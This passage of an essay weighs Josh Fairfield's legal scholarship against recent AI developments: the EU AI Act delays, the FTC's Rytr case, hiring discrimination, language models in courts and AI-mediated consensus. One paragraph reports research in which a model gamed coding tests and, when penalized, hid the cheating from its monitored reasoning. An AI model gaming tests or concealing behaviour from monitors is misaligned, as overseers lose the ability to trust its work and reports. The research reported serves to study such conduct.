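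The later history of the EU AI Act is worse for Fairfield's argument. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the high-risk duties, which include managing risks, checking training data and arranging human oversight, have not changed. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. Most high-risk duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, a little longer than the time between the tracking of Antoine Jones's Jeep and the court ruling on that tracking.

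One cause of this delay was the Act's general wording. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies wanted technical standards that defined "appropriate". The standards were late, so legislators moved the deadline. Technology did not cause the delay, because the wording had been law since 2024. Gus Hurwitz's objection about advance notice applies here on a much larger scale. The reliance on standards also affects who makes the rules, since experts from the companies sit on the committees that draft them.

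Legislators could still act faster on a harm that people had already named. Philip Haynes, writing for the AI research project ALFIE, notes that the amendments delaying the high-risk duties also tightened restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

### Rytr and the FTC

The FTC's AI cases are a test, also not Fairfield's own, of what happens to an open-ended standard when its enforcers change. In September 2024 the agency announced actions against five companies in a sweep called "Operation AI Comply," according to the law firm Reed Smith. One was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." Exaggerating what a product can do is an old form of deception, so Section 5 covered it easily.

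The case against Rytr was harder. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft e-mails, blog posts and, from April 2021, customer reviews. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the reviews contained details the user had not supplied, and so would almost certainly be false if the user published them. The FTC alleged in its complaint that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order banning it from selling any service that generates reviews. The order would have lasted 20 years.

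Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented. Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts. She also objected to using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change what they do.

In December 2025 the FTC withdrew the order by a 2–0 vote. Ferguson, by then chairman, and one other Republican were the only members of the five-seat commission, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports. The White House had told the agency to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that Rytr had never violated Section 5, because the tool had honest uses and the complaint did not show that the company knew of any dishonest ones. It repeats Ferguson's earlier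 remark that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

The second reading may well be the better one. A complaint about fake reviews is weak without an example that was published, although a company whose customer generates 10,000 reviews has some reason to wonder what they are for. Either way, the commission's membership and the president's policy had changed, but the statute and the alleged facts had not, and no court had ruled on them.

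This is a problem for Fairfield, who uses Section 5 as his example of a law that survives new technology. Its wording has survived, but what it forbids can change with an election. This also weakens the idea that FTC settlements work like common law, because judges don't usually discard a year-old precedent on instructions from the White House. Dickinson has a similar problem, because he warns about selective enforcement by government yet counts Section 5 among the general laws that make new statutes against manipulative web design unnecessary. His preference for ordinary lawsuits does offer some protection, since people who have lost money to fraud can sue no matter who is in office.

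### Discrimination that escapes detection

Victims can sue only if they can find out what happened to them, and Fairfield argues in "Generative Adversarial Discrimination" that AI will often keep them from finding out. He presented the article at a *Research Roundtable on AI, Privacy, and Discrimination* in March 2025 and later published it in a Washington and Lee law journal.

Fairfield reasons that training works like evolution, keeping whatever behavior scores well. If people penalize the discrimination they notice, the discrimination they don't notice remains. He adds that companies give their systems instructions that the people affected never see. In passages that Washington and Lee's *Josh Fairfield Publishes Articles on AI's Impact on the Law* quotes, he concludes that AI used in hiring, policing, medicine and lending will "target the intersectionally vulnerable," meaning people disadvantaged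 in more than one way, such as by both race and sex. He also says that neither humans nor AI can now detect this behavior. Discrimination law assumes that a plaintiff can prove what happened, so he wants new legal tools to detect and prevent discrimination and to penalize those who deploy discriminatory AI.

Researchers at OpenAI have reported good evidence for the mechanism. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat by making tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote about the cheating in its reasoning. When the researchers penalized it for writing about the cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. The cheating didn't involve race or sex, but if developers penalized a hiring model for writing about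 an applicant's race, the model might likewise learn to leave race out of its reasoning while still acting on it. The researchers could still tell that the model was cheating, however, which is evidence against the claim that nobody can detect such behavior.

Researchers can also detect discrimination without reading a model's reasoning. They give the model two applications that differ only in the name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the results. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Language models can also help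 write the tests. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used one to write a wide range of test cases.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested models under more realistic hiring conditions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests, but they failed once the researchers added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and the bias did not appear in the models' written reasoning. Fairfield is therefore right that a model's explanation can hide discrimination. But the models in this study favored Black over white applicants and women over men. Together with An's results, this suggests that models discriminate, but not that training reliably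 biases them against the most vulnerable.

A system can also pass current tests for fairness and still discriminate in use, as *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* shows with four case studies. And a rejected applicant can't run even the simple tests, because only the employer and its supplier can send thousands of invented résumés through the real system with its hidden instructions. Fairfield's claim is stronger as a claim about access, because the person who has to prove discrimination can seldom detect it, even though someone else often can.

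Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, shows that a plaintiff can get into court without seeing the software. Mobley is Black, over forty and disabled. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and got none of them, with some rejections arriving in the middle of the night. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. In 2025 the court let his age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Mobley still has to prove his case.

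Disparate impact suits AI well because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a machine intended to discriminate. But it also depends on who is in government. *When Machines Discriminate*, a civil rights group's report, describes how the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations without taking public comment. The doctrine remains in the federal employment statute, so Mobley can still use it.

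This complicates Fairfield's lightsaber example. The words of discrimination law need no revision to cover AI, since rejecting applicants for their race is illegal whether a person or a machine does it. But the usual ways of finding out that it happened fail with AI, and new language alone can't fix that. Legislators could give regulators the right to test hiring systems, or require employers to commission audits, as New York City has done since 2023. Judges could also borrow from Dickinson's barrel of flour example. If a system rejects one group far more often than others and only its owner can find out why, they could require the owner to explain.

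## Can law remain a shared language when machines write much of the text?

Fairfield's 2021 argument assumes that people who need a new rule can reach one by talking. In "The Last Human Question: Generative AI's Existential Threat to Consensus and Law" (West Virginia Law Review, 2026), he argues that generative AI, which produces text and images resembling what people make, threatens that ability.

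In passages that Washington and Lee quotes, Fairfield describes the danger as AI that performs human tasks well and is indifferent to human welfare, rather than a robot rebellion. This danger is partly economic, because AI can compete with human workers without needing food or shelter. But he thinks the deeper danger is to law. He calls the ability to agree on how to live together humanity's "evolutionary superpower," and says people exercise it through language and culture. When generative AI "spams the channel," it drowns out human voices, and people lose the means of reaching legal consensus, the agreement they need to make rules and follow them.

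The danger to law is worse because law is also the remedy for the economic danger. A country whose workers lose their jobs to AI could tax the companies and support the workers, but only if its people can agree to do so. In the article's abstract, Fairfield promises "specific interventions" to ensure that the way we live together continues to let humans thrive, but he does not name them there.

This seriously qualifies the argument of *Runaway Technology*. A pump changed what farmers had to agree about but produced no language itself. Generative AI changes people's circumstances and also produces much of the text in the discussions where they would work out a response. Culture may change faster than genes, as in Fairfield's comparison with ants, but software now produces text far faster than any culture can absorb it.

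All five steps of the 2021 argument can still be true. But the third step, that people revise their language when circumstances change, now holds only if they can hear one another. Fairfield already doubted that Americans could, so AI would be worsening a problem he described before ChatGPT existed.

### The love letter

Fairfield thinks nobody means the text that machines write. Computers can write a love letter, he told Washington and Lee, "but they can't mean it." He sees this as the difference between machine text and the increase in text that printing brought, which societies adapted to.

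The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that machine text is meaningless. A chatbot's love letter makes sense, but no one behind it is in love or can be blamed later for lying. A person can also mean words that somebody else wrote, as people do when they sign a greeting card with a printed verse.

Catanzaro makes a stronger claim in *The Dead Law Theory*, arguing that language models predict likely sequences of symbols without access to what the symbols mean, and that "syntax cannot generate semantics." On this view, a judge who asks ChatGPT what a statute means makes a category error, however good the model becomes. The argument resembles John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

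Fairfield can't easily borrow this argument, because he thinks words get their meaning from use. Wittgenstein's helper understood "Slab!" because he responded correctly. AI systems now respond correctly to a huge range of instructions, so by that test they understand a good deal. A follower of Wittgenstein could reply that using a word involves taking part in the life around it, and that a model that has never owed money or feared prison doesn't use "debt" or "punishment" as we do. That reply is reasonable, but it weakens as people give AI systems more work.

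People also act on machine text, and courts have had to decide the legal consequences. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Nobody at Air Canada had meant to make the offer, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him because he had reasonably relied on it.

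Law has long dealt with words that no single person means. *Artificial Meaning*, an essay by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, examines meanings produced by entities other than individual people, including an AI that makes legal rules. A legislature is a familiar example, since hundreds of members vote for a statute that their staff drafted and that many of them haven't read in full, and the statute still has a meaning. The lack of an author who means the words therefore can't be enough to disqualify machine text.

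So meaning as use weakens Fairfield's premise but makes his conclusion more worrying. If words get their meaning from use, and machines write much of the text, then the companies that train the machines gain some influence over what words mean. As a trivial example of machines affecting usage, scientists began writing "delve" much more often after ChatGPT appeared, because the model overused it. A shift in what people mean by "consent" would matter far more and be harder to notice.

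### Natural language and code

Fairfield also distinguishes natural language, which people speak, from code. He told Washington and Lee University that each can express some things the other can't. In *Governing the Interface Between Natural and Formal Language in Smart Contracts*, Fairfield and Selvadurai (2022) apply this distinction to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically. They argue that the parties' expectations determine what they owe each other, and that the code only executes the deal. They think courts should be able to step in when the code acts against the parties' understanding.

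The best-known dispute of this kind never reached a court. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and took ether then worth more than $50 million. The code had allowed this, but most of Ethereum's users decided that it was not what investors had agreed to, and rewrote the ledger to return the money. A minority kept the old ledger going as a separate currency.

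Language models make the distinction harder to apply. They are software, but a person can tell one to "cancel anything I don't need" and it will act. A programmer once had to define "need" in advance, but a model interprets the word while carrying out the instruction. If the model cancels the wrong thing, Fairfield and Selvadurai's principle still gives a sensible answer because it is based on what the person expected.

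### Language models in court

If a model can interpret "need," it may also be able to interpret a contract. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) propose that courts use language models for this. Judges have long disagreed about how much evidence to consider besides the contract. Sticking to the text is cheaper and more predictable, but looking at the context is fairer. Arbel and Hoffman think models offer a middle path because they can take in a lot of context cheaply.

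One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is a prenuptial agreement that depended on when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed." One petition had been filed and withdrawn, and another was filed later. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked which petition counted. The model assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" as its next word and 0.68% to "first." They don't want models to make the final decision, and they warn readers not to take the numbers literally.

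Arbel defends the method more broadly in the University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, on the grounds that models learn from more text than anyone could read in a hundred lifetimes and so reflect how people in many communities now use words. This is a serious argument for anyone who believes that meaning is use, because millions of people wrote that text, far more than the few editors who write a dictionary.

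Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has tried the method. In a 2024 insurance case, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping," and the answer was yes. In a later case, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would mean a longer sentence. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what the phrase ordinarily means. Their answers consistently defined it as requiring tangible force. The court still held that the longer sentence applied.

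Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reply to this work in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). They say the method has a reliability gap, because small changes to the model, its settings or the question can change the answer, often enough to change who would win. They also say it has an epistemic gap, because nobody has shown that a model's predictions measure legal meaning. Better models may close the reliability gap, since Davinci-003 dates from 2022 and AI has improved a lot since then.

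The epistemic gap is harder to close. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a model's predictions are useful only if they match the judgments of the relevant community of speakers and listeners. This is close to Fairfield's view of meaning. If a judge describes the setting in which people used a word, a model can take that into account, but the judge still has to decide whose usage counts.

Arbel and Hoffman count it as an advantage that their method gives a "majoritarian reading." That suits an insurance policy, which ordinary people buy expecting its words to have their ordinary meaning, but it fits Fairfield's idea of legal change much less well. New language for an injury starts with a minority, so a judge who asks what most people mean by a phrase will tend to find the older meaning. The activist Tarana Burke, for example, was using "Me Too" to talk about sexual abuse in 2006, more than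 a decade before most people had heard it used that way.

Some lawyers would go further and let models decide whole cases. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has given Claude entire case files and had it write the opinions, which he found persuasive. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that people could trust a well-argued opinion partly because someone had to reason through the case to write it. Since a model can produce the opinion by a completely different process, they think a persuasive opinion is now weaker evidence that anyone reasoned well.

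Judges can also use AI without handing over the decision. Avery (2026) recounts that in 2023 Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, publicly described using generative AI to help draft his judgments. Birss said he already knew the answer when he asked for a summary of the law, and that he took responsibility for what he put in the judgment.

Fairfield has asked why "no one wants an AI to be their judge" even though AI can write an opinion. Unikowsky's enthusiasm shows that "no one" is too strong, but most people probably share the intuition. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason that doesn't depend on whether machines can mean things. They suggest that in some contexts people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A human judge lives under the law and could be a defendant. This fits Fairfield's view that law belongs to the people who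 live under it.

### AI trained on AI

If judges rely on models, their opinions will quote the models' answers, and later models will learn from those opinions. A model's guess about what a word means would then count as evidence of how people use it.

Fairfield described a similar loop in nature in "Clean Data: Recursion as Pollution in Environmental AI," a 2025 article. According to Washington and Lee's *Josh Fairfield Publishes Article in Oxford Intersections*, he argues that corrupted training data is a new form of pollution. When people carry out an AI system's recommended change to a landscape, the changed landscape becomes data for the next system. For example, if a model wrongly recommends planting pines on a moor and people plant them, a later model may learn from the data that pines belong there.

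Fairfield fears that the spread of machine-written text could lead to model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. Rare cases disappear first, and the output becomes less varied. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that popular predictions of catastrophe rest on a misunderstanding of the research. Collapse is most severe when machine output replaces the original data, and developers can avoid much of it by keeping the human data and adding to it. Models have kept improving as the internet has filled with their output.

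That is reassuring about the models, but less so about law. Even if models write excellent prose, it could become harder to separate the record of how people use words from the record of how machines do. If rare uses disappeared from the human record, law would lose the part of language that Fairfield thinks new law comes from.

### Does machine text drown people out?

People could flood a lawmaking process before generative AI existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Many of the fakes repeated the same wording, which made them easier to spot, but with generative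 AI the student could have made every comment different.

Scientists have faced a different kind of flood on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. From October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap.

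Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed submissions. The cap is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

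It isn't clear that these papers are drowning out human voices, since many are human voices. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who opposes the cap, argues that research done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She wrote her post by complaining to Claude, having it organize her complaints, then arguing with it and revising the draft, and she plainly means what the post says. But moderators have to spend time on sincere papers too, so text can crowd out other text even when its authors mean every word. Fairfield's warning about volume therefore doesn't depend on his view that machines can't mean what they write.

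The arXiv cap gives some support to Fairfield's earlier optimism, because a community changed its rules when its circumstances changed. But arXiv can decide what it hosts, whereas a democracy that limited each citizen to two political statements a month would be silencing the people it wanted to hear.

The best evidence against Fairfield comes from an experiment in which AI helped people agree. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published it in *Science* in 2024. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticized the leading statement, and the system revised it.

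The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly designed to represent the British population. The study shows that machine-written text can help people reach a consensus, but not that AI is better than a skilled mediator, because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also didn't check facts.

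The conditions were very different from those Fairfield fears. The researchers chose the participants and the questions, and nobody could flood the discussion. Every opinion came from a person, and the members judged the result. Taiwan has used software in a similar way, and The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* describes the results as very promising. When Taiwan's government was deciding how to regulate Uber in 2015, people posted short statements and voted on each other's on a platform called Polis. They couldn't reply to one another, so they had little chance to fight. People wrote all the statements, and the software picked out those that opposing groups both supported.

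Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey are more pessimistic than Fairfield. Their paper *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law, universities, a free press and civic life, even when nobody misuses them, according to Hendrix's summary in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026). They reject the idea that these systems are neutral tools for doing the same work more cheaply. Fairfield thinks such institutions consist largely of language, so he fears much the same loss, but he still proposes ways to prevent it. And if AI were incompatible with civic life by design, it would be hard to explain why the British groups moved closer together.

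Hartzog and Silbey make a stronger argument when they ask who controls the systems. The designers of the British experiment wanted the groups to find their own common ground. A government or company could train a similar mediator to move people toward its preferred position, and a group that had just reached agreement might have little reason to suspect that it had been manipulated.
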